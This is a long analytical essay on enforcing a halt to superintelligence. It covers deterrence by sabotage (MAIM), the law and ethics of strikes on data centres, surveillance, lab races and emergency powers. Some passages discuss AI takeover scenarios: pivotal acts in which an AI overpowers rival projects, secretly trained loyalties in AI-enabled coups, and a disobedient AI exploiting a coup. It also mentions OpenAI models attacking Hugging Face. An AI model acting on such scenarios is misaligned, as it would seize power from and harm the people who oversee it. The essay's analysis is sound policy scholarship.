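States might use force against each other's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a way to turn that prospect into a stable arrangement. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They called their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate. MAIM is meant to deter governments from trying to dominate the world through AI, because each would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin covertly, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, strike data centres.

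MAIM needs much less agreement than a treaty. A government that thinks extinction is a fantasy may still fear that a rival will use AI to dominate it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that mutual threats of sabotage may arise by default. States have sabotaged weapons programmes before, including Nazi Germany's, Iran's and North Korea's. But the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and disrupt it.

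Critics doubt that either condition would hold. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that observing a rival's progress is harder than the proposal suggests. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says this is partly because AI improves gradually and even developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do. Hendrycks suggested a red line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated research, which he expected to take months to produce a superintelligence, but MIRI thought it might go too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues also hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept inspections. MIRI found this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't detect without the inspections.

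Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected about 11% of those it could have reached. An AI developer can restore a saved copy of a damaged model and spread its work over several sites. If a delay won't deter a government that expects permanent dominance, its rivals have to threaten something besides the AI project, which brings them closer to general war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

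Supporters reply in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the tension comes from the attempt to build superintelligence, so it would exist without MAIM. That is a fair answer to anyone who assumes the race would otherwise be calm, but it doesn't show that threats would make the race safer. MIRI prefers to draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. It has a rival plan to promote, but it is probably right that outsiders can monitor these more easily.

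Its doubt about delay also applies to its own treaty. *Refining MAIM* reports no tabletop exercise in which even physical strikes halted AI development. A strike would achieve more if the treaty had already left the violator with few chips and no way to buy others.

### Predictable and avoidable force

Sabotage under MAIM could be secret, and its victims might never learn what rule they had broken. Yudkowsky wants enforcement to be public, and he thinks this matters morally. In his 2026 essay he argues that in a well-run society the state's violence is "predictable and avoidable". Only a few institutions may use it, ordinary people can learn their rules, and people know they won't be shot if they pay their taxes. He wants Altman to live under a law against building superintelligence, and to fear no violence except what the law threatens if he breaks it.

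The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart valued criminal law for a similar reason. People who know the rules can choose whether to risk a penalty, and can plan their lives around that choice.

But force can be predictable and avoidable without being legitimate. A gangster who charges every shop in a street the same weekly sum meets both conditions. So would someone who announced that he would burn down any data centre above a certain size. Some unjust laws are predictable but unavoidable, such as the Nuremberg Laws of 1935, which classified people as Jews by their grandparents. Yudkowsky accepts that lawful force can be terribly unjust and claims only that people are better off when they can avoid it. That is true, but it doesn't settle who may enforce a ban on AI.

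One objection to his view is that legitimacy comes from following norms rather than from being a state. In the 1640s the English Parliament fought Charles I, who had raised taxes without its consent. The king had as good a claim as anyone to be the state, but Parliament's supporters said he had lost his right to their obedience by breaking the law. Parliament's side had a mixed record of its own. In December 1648 the army expelled the members who wanted to negotiate with the king, and the remaining members put him on trial. Still, the objection is largely correct. A government that jails its critics under secret orders is using force lawlessly, even though it is a state.

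This doesn't help a lone arsonist, who has no assembly behind him and follows no rule that others have accepted, but it is more of a problem for governments. If the United States bombed a foreign data centre in breach of rules it had agreed to, the fact that a state had carried out the attack wouldn't make it lawful.

Countries that never signed the treaty are the hardest case. Publishing the threat years in advance would not distinguish a coalition from a gangster, because governments could predict and avoid a strike, but a gangster's victims can also predict and avoid his violence. Yudkowsky himself acknowledges that most treaties bind only their signatories, and that declaring an intention to strike other countries would be extraordinary.

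But countries also have some duties they haven't consented to. A country may not poison a river that flows into its neighbour, even if it has signed no treaty about rivers. In the Trail Smelter case, which ended in 1941, an arbitration tribunal ordered Canada to pay for damage that fumes from a Canadian smelter had done in Washington State, and to control the fumes. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and nobody proposed attacking the smelter. The case supports a duty not to endanger other countries much better than it supports a right to enforce that duty with military force.

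It also matters who can predict and avoid the force. A dictator can prevent a strike by closing his data centre, but a technician who works there can't close it, may not know what the machines are training and might go to prison for walking out. A lawful strike is hardly easier for her to avoid than a private attack. A coalition could reduce this wrong by warning the staff, provided the warning didn't give the government time to move the chips.

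### What the UN Charter allows

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that threatening force is unlawful whenever using it would be, so threatening to bomb countries outside an AI treaty might break the law even if no attack followed.

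Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence. Many states and lawyers think it covers an imminent attack. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who complained in 1841 that British forces had destroyed an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. He wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

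Force that meets something like this test is pre-emptive. Preventive force is aimed at a threat that may develop later, and most international lawyers consider it illegal without the Council's approval. The MIRI draft calls its measures "pre-emptive", but bombing a training run that might produce a dangerous system next year would be preventive. The draft requires evidence that a government is doing prohibited work or imminently intends to. But that wouldn't show that an attack is imminent, and training a model is hard to call an armed attack if its developers mean no harm.

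The coalition would have a stronger legal case if it went to the Security Council. The Council can declare something a threat to peace and authorise force before anyone has attacked. It can also bind countries that have signed nothing, as it did in 2004 when it ordered all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists. But Britain, France and Russia each have a veto, as do the United States and China.

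A treaty can't get around vetoes in the UN Security Council. Its members can't give themselves rights over non-members, and where it conflicts with the UN Charter, the Charter prevails. Members could perhaps consent in advance to strikes on their own territory. Governments do invite foreign troops in, but lawyers dispute whether earlier consent remains valid when the present government objects.

If a project really were about to kill everyone and one country vetoed action, few people would want the others to wait. Walzer's idea of a supreme emergency was meant for political communities in desperate danger. But a rule also has to guide governments that are mistaken or lying. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq, largely to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. The following year, a UN panel argued that if one state may act preventively on its own judgement, all may.

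### Would a strike be a just war?

Legal or not, a strike would have to meet the moral conditions that philosophers apply to war. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer argues that a state may strike first if its enemy clearly intends to injure it, if the enemy is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. A rogue AI project might meet the last two conditions. It would probably fail the first, because its leaders presumably don't want to die in a catastrophe themselves. But recklessness can endanger others as much as malice does, and on a large enough scale it could plausibly be a just cause for war.

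War must also be the last resort. Scher and colleagues mention ways to make bombing less necessary. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently, or require chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences. They could also put important sites in third countries, which could confiscate them. Governments would have to arrange these measures before a crisis, and a coalition that hadn't done so would have a weak claim that it had no choice but to bomb.

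Those who fight must also intend to remove the danger, not to gain something else. The countries that lead in AI would profit from keeping everyone else behind, whether or not superintelligence was a threat. The draft prohibits conquest, but that addresses only part of the temptation.

A strike on a data centre can also harm the people who depend on it. Iran struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in early 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel. As Just Security explained, the law of armed conflict governs such attacks whether or not the attacker was entitled to use force. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) noted that some banking operators in the Emirates reported outages. It also cited an accidental fire at a French data centre in 2021, which took down more than 3.6 million web pages. Striking a cluster used only for training would disrupt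 fewer civilian services, but a government expecting a strike could put the cluster in the same building as a hospital's records.

### The risk of nuclear war

Proportionality requires that a war do more good than harm. For a strike on a nuclear-armed country, the main potential harm is nuclear war. Let *a* be the amount by which the strike lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *b* the amount by which it raises the chance of nuclear war. If the catastrophe would kill *A* people and the war would kill *W*, the strike saves lives in expectation only if *a* × *A* is greater than *b* × *W*.

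Suppose that a project has a 20% chance of killing all 8 billion people, and that a strike has only a 5% chance of preventing this, because the project might survive or someone else might build the same system. The strike then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, which saves 80 million lives in expectation. But the strike could also lead to nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. If the strike raises the chance of such a war by one percentage point, it causes 50 million deaths in expectation, which is fewer than it prevents. If it raises the chance by two points, it causes 100 million and shouldn't go ahead.

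Other estimates give very different limits:

| Chance that the project would kill everyone | Chance that the strike would prevent it | Expected lives saved | Added risk of nuclear war at which the strike stops being worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 2 billion | 40 percentage points |
| 20% | 5% | 80 million | 1.6 points |
| 1% | 5% | 4 million | 0.08 points |
| 0.1% | 5% | 400,000 | 0.008 points |

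The acceptable risk in the top row is 5,000 times as high as in the bottom row, and informed people hold views across most of that range. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate *b* either. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons, since doing so would end badly for it. He may be right, but that would be harder to claim about Russia. When his *TIME* article appeared, some readers thought the plan made sense only if doom was nearly certain, while others replied that a 10% or 20% chance would be enough. Both groups could be reasoning correctly from different values of *a* and *b*.

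Counting future people makes the calculation even more sensitive to its assumptions. If extinction would also prevent a quadrillion future lives, and humanity would recover from any nuclear war, then the calculation justifies a strike that makes nuclear war certain, even in the bottom row. But if a nuclear war had a 1% chance of ending humanity's future, the acceptable added risk in that row would drop to about half a percentage point. Whether the calculation justifies a strike would therefore depend on a guess about how well the survivors of a nuclear war would do.

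These figures are for a single strike, whereas a public threat is meant to make strikes unnecessary. If the threat worked, it would bring the same benefit without a war. But leaders can't make a threat credible unless they are ready to carry it out, and an enemy might defy it.

### The Baruch Plan and Bertrand Russell

The United States faced a similar choice when it alone had atomic bombs. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would control the dangerous stages of atomic energy, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment that no country could veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

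The Soviet Union opposed the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, and its opposition ended the plan. It wanted the American bombs destroyed before controls began, and it expected the United States and its allies to outvote it on any punishment. A freeze on AI would raise the same suspicion, because a few countries would be ahead when it began. MIRI's draft agreement addresses this for China by giving it a leading role equal to that of the United States, but it leaves every other country in roughly the position the Soviet Union was in.

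The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been jailed for opposing the First World War, argued between 1945 and 1948 that the West should use its atomic monopoly to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control, and threaten war if it refused. He expected Moscow to give way, but wrote in a private letter in 1948 that war would be worthwhile even if it left western Europe in ruins.

Russell later led protests against nuclear weapons, and his account of this period changed. In 1953 he dismissed the story that he had supported preventive war as a communist invention. In a BBC interview in 1959 he admitted it was true and said he didn't repent of it. He explained that he had wanted to threaten war and had thought the threat would work, but that nobody can threaten without being prepared to have their bluff called. Scholars still argue over how far he favoured war itself.

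The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and the two sides never fought a nuclear war. Russell had been too sure that the world must choose between international control and disaster. His defenders can say that the world was lucky, especially during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and one good outcome can't show how large the risk was. But a war in 1948 would have killed a great many people to prevent a war that didn't happen. Russell was one of the cleverest people alive and had thought hard about the subject, so anyone who feels equally sure about AI should worry that they might be wrong too.

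### Strikes on Iraq and Iran

In June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to operate. The attack killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

Yudkowsky cites the strike on Osirak as a precedent and suggests that without it, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. In 2011 the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who had studied Iraqi sources, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. She found that before the attack Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb, but had no firm programme to build one. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. After the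 attack, Saddam Hussein began a secret programme that enriched uranium instead and eventually employed thousands of people. It ended only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and inspectors dismantled what they found.

Saddam might have started such a programme anyway, and strikes don't always backfire. Syria isn't known to have rebuilt a suspected reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But Osirak shows that *a* can be negative. A government that lost a visible data centre might build several hidden ones, and it would have learned to keep inspectors away from them.

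Iran is a more recent test. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, the day after the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its inspection duties. The United States joined nine days later, and its targets included the underground plant at Fordow. The strikes did heavy damage, but Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency, whose inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

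The two countries attacked again on 28 February 2026. According to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, Iran and the United States had agreed to keep negotiating at talks in Geneva two days earlier. The attack killed Iran's supreme leader, and a strike on a girls' primary school reportedly killed nearly a hundred children. The Center opposes the war and describes it as part of a pattern of states ignoring legal limits. Whether or not Iran had to be stopped, a campaign against nuclear sites had spread far beyond them in eight months. Countries will consider that when deciding whether to trust a treaty that promises only narrow, last-resort strikes.

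### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have had more success with bargains. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, is a large part of the reason. Countries without the weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. The treaty doesn't authorise anyone to bomb a violator. American security guarantees also helped, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan, which both relied on its protection, to abandon their weapons programmes.

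The MIRI draft borrows from this bargain by letting members keep using existing AI as long as inspectors are satisfied. But the nuclear treaty can survive some failures. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions haven't made it give up its weapons. Deterrence has so far kept all four countries from using a nuclear weapon in war. If Yudkowsky is right about superintelligence, a ban couldn't survive one such failure, because deterrence works on governments and the danger would come from a machine that its own government couldn't control.

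## Would the power needed to stop AI be a danger of its own?

If one hidden project could kill everyone, a ban on superintelligence needs enforcement that almost never fails. Governments rarely enforce any law that well. Murder, for example, has been banned for thousands of years and still happens. An authority that could enforce the ban would have extraordinary power over everyone else, and people who fear AI might reasonably fear that authority too.

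### The urn of inventions

The best-known argument for such powers, Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), is about technology in general. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed, or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and a technology can't be uninvented.

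In his main example, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, some metal and a battery, whereas a real atomic bomb needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Out of billions of people, a few would do it, from hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity. A government could close its physics departments to keep the method secret, but the physicists it dismissed would wonder why, and some of them would work it out.

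Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, and no world body can reliably settle the gravest disputes between states. People's motives also vary widely, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of half of world output for more than a decade. He distinguishes four ways it could happen:

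| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, without knowing how dangerous it is | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can bring it about | Nuclear bombs made from household materials |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first is safe |
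| 2b | Very many people each gain by doing a little damage | A much worse version of global warming |

Superintelligence could fit more than one of Bostrom's types. He puts a race to build it under type 2a, because competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone who takes bigger risks. If hobbyists could train a superintelligence at home, the problem would be type 1. The type matters because surveillance of citizens might stop a lone bomb-maker but does little about governments racing each other. Bostrom also suggests that states' stronger control over their own populations may have made wars between them worse, since the bloodiest wars relied on efficient conscription, taxation and propaganda.

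### Surveillance and world government

Bostrom considers four remedies. He thinks halting all technological development is unrealistic, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. Improving people's motives wouldn't do enough, since he guesses that halving the number of people willing to destroy civilisation might cut type-1 risk by only 5% or 10%. The other two are preventive policing, which would have to be extremely effective, and strong global governance. He thinks these two together could deal with most of the dangers.

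He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. Software would examine the recordings and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or the police. He estimates that covering the whole world would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

He isn't proposing this, and he chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it's false. He concludes only that it gives people a reason to favour stronger surveillance and global governance, and that other reasons may outweigh this one. He would start with narrower steps, such as background checks for staff in certain biology laboratories.

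Still, he says almost nothing about the drawbacks, because he assumes that readers know them. He also accepts that the hypothesis would allow one dominant superpower to impose the necessary controls on everyone else, even if some of its means were illegitimate. Someone frightened enough could easily accept the idea of such a superpower and ignore his qualifications.

Others dispute how likely a black ball is. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubted that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned about relying too much on governance. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, expects that somebody will one day discover simple "recipes for ruin", and that superintelligence will make this happen sooner. He admits that he relies partly on intuition, and that people trained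 in different fields have different intuitions about how much destructive potential is hidden in nature.

### Comparing the two risks

The main objection is that such powers would outlast their purpose, or that somebody would use them for another. Bostrom discusses a surveillance system that a government builds in advance and leaves mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building it creates a risk even if nobody intends to activate it fully. Officials might respect the rules for years until a worse government took over. A world government would have a similar weakness. If a bad ideology captured one country, people could still see that something else works better in neighbouring countries, but under a world government they would have no other country to compare with.

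Bostrom replies that if a government starts building a careful system in calm times, that might keep it from building a cruder one in a panic. He adds that the system's designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone used it, and that even if it did make tyranny more likely, it might still be worth building. The first reply seems the weakest, because a panicking government could just as well take over the careful system and remove its safeguards.

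Suppose controls on AI would lower the chance of extinction by *c* and raise the chance of a permanent worldwide tyranny by *t*, and that the tyranny would be *k* times as bad as extinction. The controls are worthwhile only if *c* is greater than *k* × *t*. If *c* is two percentage points and *t* is three, they are worthwhile only if the tyranny would be less than two-thirds as bad as extinction. A permanent tyranny would probably count as an existential catastrophe itself, since humanity would lose most of its prospects, so people who care about the far future can't treat it as a minor harm. Nobody has a better way to estimate *t* than they have for *c*.

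### How much control would a halt need?

Bostrom imagined his surveillance cameras for a world in which anybody could destroy a city. Training a leading AI model currently takes many thousands of specialised chips and as much electricity as a town uses, so nobody can do it at home. One company in Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could count the chips as they leave the factory, license the places that use them in bulk, and send inspectors.

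If there were a few thousand large chip sites, inspecting them would take a lot of work, but not an unreasonable amount. The International Atomic Energy Agency already applies safeguards at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations, with a few hundred inspectors. The owners of large chip sites are also fairly easy to deter, because they are mostly companies with money to lose and executives who don't want to go to prison. The main loss of privacy would fall on businesses that rent a great deal of computing, since inspectors would need to know which jobs were training runs. A security service might want a list of those customers for other reasons, but the inspections wouldn't require individuals to wear cameras.

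Policing individuals is much harder. Suppose ten million people could build a dangerous system and one in a million of them would try. Even if the police stopped each of those ten attempts with 99% reliability, which would be an excellent record for any ordinary crime, there would be nearly a 10% chance that at least one succeeded. To do much better, the police would probably have to watch all ten million people.

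How long governments could avoid this depends on how quickly the computing needed to train a model falls. For a model that needs 10,000 chips today, the table compares MIRI's estimate, a fall of two-thirds a year, with a slower decline.

| Years from now | Chips needed if the requirement falls by two-thirds a year | Chips needed if it falls by a third a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
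| 3 | 370 | 2,960 |
| 6 | 14 | 880 |
| 9 | 1 | 260 |

The model would drop below the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty in about six years at the faster rate and about sixteen at the slower one. Better chips would shorten both periods, but the trend might flatten as researchers run out of easy improvements.

So a long halt would have to restrict research into efficiency, as MIRI's draft does, or extend inspections from data centres to offices and eventually homes. An early email that OpenAI has published called massive clusters of computers helpful but less important than powerful ideas. That seems to underestimate the clusters, given what companies have since spent on them, but the numbers in the table fall because of ideas.

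Bostrom gives laser enrichment of uranium as a precedent for restricting research. He would discourage work on it because it could make bomb material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy wouldn't make up for that. But few people need to enrich uranium, whereas making programs run on less hardware is a large part of ordinary computer science. Banning that work would limit what thousands of researchers may study and publish, and somebody would have to read their work to enforce the ban. The ban might also fail, since researchers elsewhere could discover the same methods.

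A halt of a few years therefore looks possible with controls not much more intrusive than nuclear inspections, while a halt of several decades might need far more intrusive ones. Campaigners who win support for inspecting data centres shouldn't treat that support as consent to search laptops later.

### Pivotal acts

A company with a sufficiently powerful AI might act without waiting for governments. The argument for such a "pivotal act" starts from the worry that several developers will reach superintelligence within a few years of each other. Even if the first one makes its system safe, a careless rival may soon build one that kills everybody. On this argument, the first developer should therefore use its AI to shut the others down. Yudkowsky's usual example in 2022 was an AI that destroys the specialised chips everyone else would need.

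Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, answered the argument that year. He agreed that unsafe AI could cause extinction and that the world would have to stop careless projects, but he saw no reason why the company that built the first safe system must be the one to stop them. The company would probably build weaker systems with surprising abilities first, and it could show these to influential people who had doubted that such systems were possible. Those people could then help regulate everyone.

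Critch also thought the plan would do harm long before anybody carried it out. A company that intends to overpower its rivals has to hire people who are comfortable with that, and they will find it hard to cooperate with outsiders or to trust a new colleague who objects. Staff who leave will talk, and rivals who hear of the plan will fear for their property, and perhaps their safety, so they will hurry and take more risks. Once the company has a powerful system, its staff will feel pressure to use it before somebody stops them, just when they should be testing it.

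He thought humanity should develop some way to disable hardware if an AI escaped control or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, but that AI developers were the wrong people to prepare it. As far as he could tell, none of the leading companies had such a plan, but he had met at least a dozen people who seriously recommended one.

Supporters of pivotal acts can reply that Critch's plan may not be enough. He relied on alarming demonstrations to persuade governments to act, but when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in 2026, no ban on advanced research followed. Regulation in one country would also leave developers in other countries free to continue. If the likely alternative is extinction, distrust and haste may be worth risking.

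The plan doesn't have a good chance of working, which weakens that reply. The company would need an AI able to overpower every rival, including projects run by nuclear-armed states, and would need to be sure of controlling it when hardly anybody knew how. A weaker AI would be easier to control but less able to overpower rivals. Yudkowsky himself was very pessimistic about this in 2022, and since 2023 he has campaigned for a treaty instead. A government that discovered the plan might also attack first. Even if no gentler plan is sufficient, this one may not be either.

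### Better us than them

Most developers have the more modest ambition of building AI before someone worse does. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. They and several others founded OpenAI that December.

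In 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind, which Google owned and Demis Hassabis ran, was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be really bad news because of what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" (Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*). Greg Brockman, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk, hoped it would be a neutral group that turned the conversation towards "humanity winning" (*OpenAI Email Archives*).

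By the following year the founders were afraid of one another. In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (artificial general intelligence), according to Futurism's *The goal of OpenAI is to make the future good*. Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* gives more of the message. Musk had insisted on being chief executive of the new company while saying that he hated being one. His colleagues expected him to keep his control as they got closer to AGI, whatever he intended at the time. They reminded him that OpenAI existed to avoid "an AGI dictatorship", which he feared Hassabis might create, and argued that it made no sense to build a company in which Musk could create one.

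Brockman and Sutskever also had doubts about Altman. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reported that they asked him whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it fitted with his political goals.

None of this shows that anyone was planning a dictatorship. The founders were quarrelling over who would run a company, and the emails came out in a lawsuit between them. According to Semafor's *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict doesn't show which of them was right. But the founders knew each other well, shared the same fear and still couldn't agree on whom to trust with the technology, and strangers or rival governments will find agreement harder.

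People who worried about dangerous AI developers have now founded several AI companies themselves. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and started xAI in 2023. Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Sutskever co-founded another company in 2024. Their motives differed, and for some they surely included money.

Anthropic describes its position as a bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers who focus on safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. It also said in 2023 that some safety research needs the most capable models, and that a leading company can influence laws and industry habits. This argument has some merit, since Anthropic's support for California's SB 53 carried weight partly because the law would bind the company. Anthropic also had an early version of its chatbot, Claude, in 2022 and chose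 to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The race sped up anyway after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Even a more careful company can increase the danger by joining the race to build superintelligence. Suppose a careful company would build it with a 10% chance of catastrophe and a careless one with a 20% chance. If the careful company stays out, the risk is 20%. If it competes and is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 15%. But suppose competition makes both companies cut corners, raising their risks to 16% and 30%. The average is then 23%, which is higher than if the careful company had stayed out.

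Bostrom makes a related point about developers who say that somebody else will build a technology if they don't. He argues that their work is a waste of time unless it makes the technology arrive sooner, in which case it also brings the danger forward. Even a month could matter if others are using that time to build defences.

Bostrom also describes how mutual fear can make a race reasonable for everyone in it. In 1942 scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Their calculations ruled it out. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1% chance and needed ten more years to settle the question. The project's leaders would have wanted to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would not wait. A German leader who feared the Americans could have reasoned the same way. In reality Germany never came close to a bomb,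 and most of the American project's scientists stayed on after Germany surrendered. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was a rare exception. He left in 1944 after concluding that there was no German bomb to beat.

Each AI company can sincerely believe that it is the careful one, though they can't all be right. A company that races only because others do should want a rule that stops every company at once. By that test, Anthropic's call for government to have the power to block dangerous releases was encouraging, as were the remarks about slowing down that the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI made to the UN Security Council in 2026.

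These statements leave each company to judge for itself how much slowing is necessary. OpenAI promised more specifically in its 2018 charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that gets close to AGI first, and to help it instead. But only OpenAI can decide when this has happened, and it would have to admit that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy. Shareholders may also object, including Anthropic's, now that its shares trade publicly. A public promise to stop if every other leading company stops, like the one the hunger striker Michaël Trazzi wanted from DeepMind, would be easier to keep and easier for outsiders to check.

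### AI-enabled coups

The argument about careful developers usually concerns whether the AI will obey. Nielsen thinks the amount of power it gives whoever controls it matters more, because a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous harm in the hands of a tyrant or a doomsday cult. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought treat a seizure of power by a few people as a catastrophe in itself, even if the AI does exactly what those people want.

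Someone who wants to seize a country has always needed a great many others. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this check by doing their jobs, and they describe three ways in which a small group might benefit:

- A head of state or company could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person.
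- Someone could secretly train such a loyalty into systems that the army or government later adopts.
- A few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion or hacking.

They suggest that developers and governments agree on rules against using AI in this way, let outsiders inspect systems for hidden loyalties, and share powerful abilities among several institutions so that none can dominate the rest. Military AI should refuse to take part in a coup. Sharing dangerous abilities more widely can conflict with efforts to keep them away from criminals, since there are more places to steal them from.

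One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought a successful coup would be evidence that the AI was safe, since it would have handed power to the person who gave the orders. But the commenter also thought that attempting a coup would help a disobedient AI. The plotter would have to trust AI systems to take control and couldn't easily use people to check them, so a system with its own aims would have an excellent opportunity to pursue them.

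Much the same applies to a pivotal act. Its planners would also be using an AI that nobody else controls to overpower everybody else. They may have kinder intentions than a would-be dictator, but their victims would have only their word for that. People who gather power for good ends are also prone to misjudge themselves, as Yudkowsky warned in 2008.

If a government closed every private AI laboratory and moved the work into a secret project of its own, one group would have sole access to the technology, which might make a coup easier. A halt that also bound the government and its army would avoid this, so there is good reason to exempt neither.

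### Limits on emergency powers

Any government that enforced a halt would need some power to act quickly, for instance to cut the electricity to an illegal training run. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI advise governments to avoid heavy regulation for now but rapidly build the institutions, sources of information and legal authority they might need, because building them takes years. Legislators who write a law before an emergency have time to put limits in it. But whoever won the next election could use the law too, so those limits need to be good.

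The power to stop AI should be narrow, because emergency powers can be used against people who have nothing to do with the emergency. After terrorists killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015, France declared a state of emergency, and within weeks the authorities had used it to put 24 climate activists under house arrest before a UN climate conference. A law for AI emergencies could let officials stop training runs above a published size and do nothing else. It could also forbid the police to use any register of chip owners for other investigations.

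Expiry dates help only if renewal is difficult. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. South Africa's constitution makes renewal harder. A state of emergency there lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes raising the required majority with successive extensions until it reaches 80%.

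Ackerman's rule works well for a riot or an invasion, which will end, but the danger from AI might last for decades. Just over a fifth of the legislature could eventually let the developers start again by voting against renewal. A sensible compromise would let the power to seize equipment without a court order expire within weeks, but keep the limit on training runs as an ordinary law until a majority repeals it.

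Control should also be divided. One agency could detect a suspicious training run, another could order it to stop, and a judge might have to confirm the order within days. Bostrom suggests building this into the technology, so that a monitoring system works only when several independent parties give permission, and reveals only what each official needs to know. But every extra party can cause delay or refuse, so it may be better to let one agency impose a short stop by itself and require the others' consent to prolong it.

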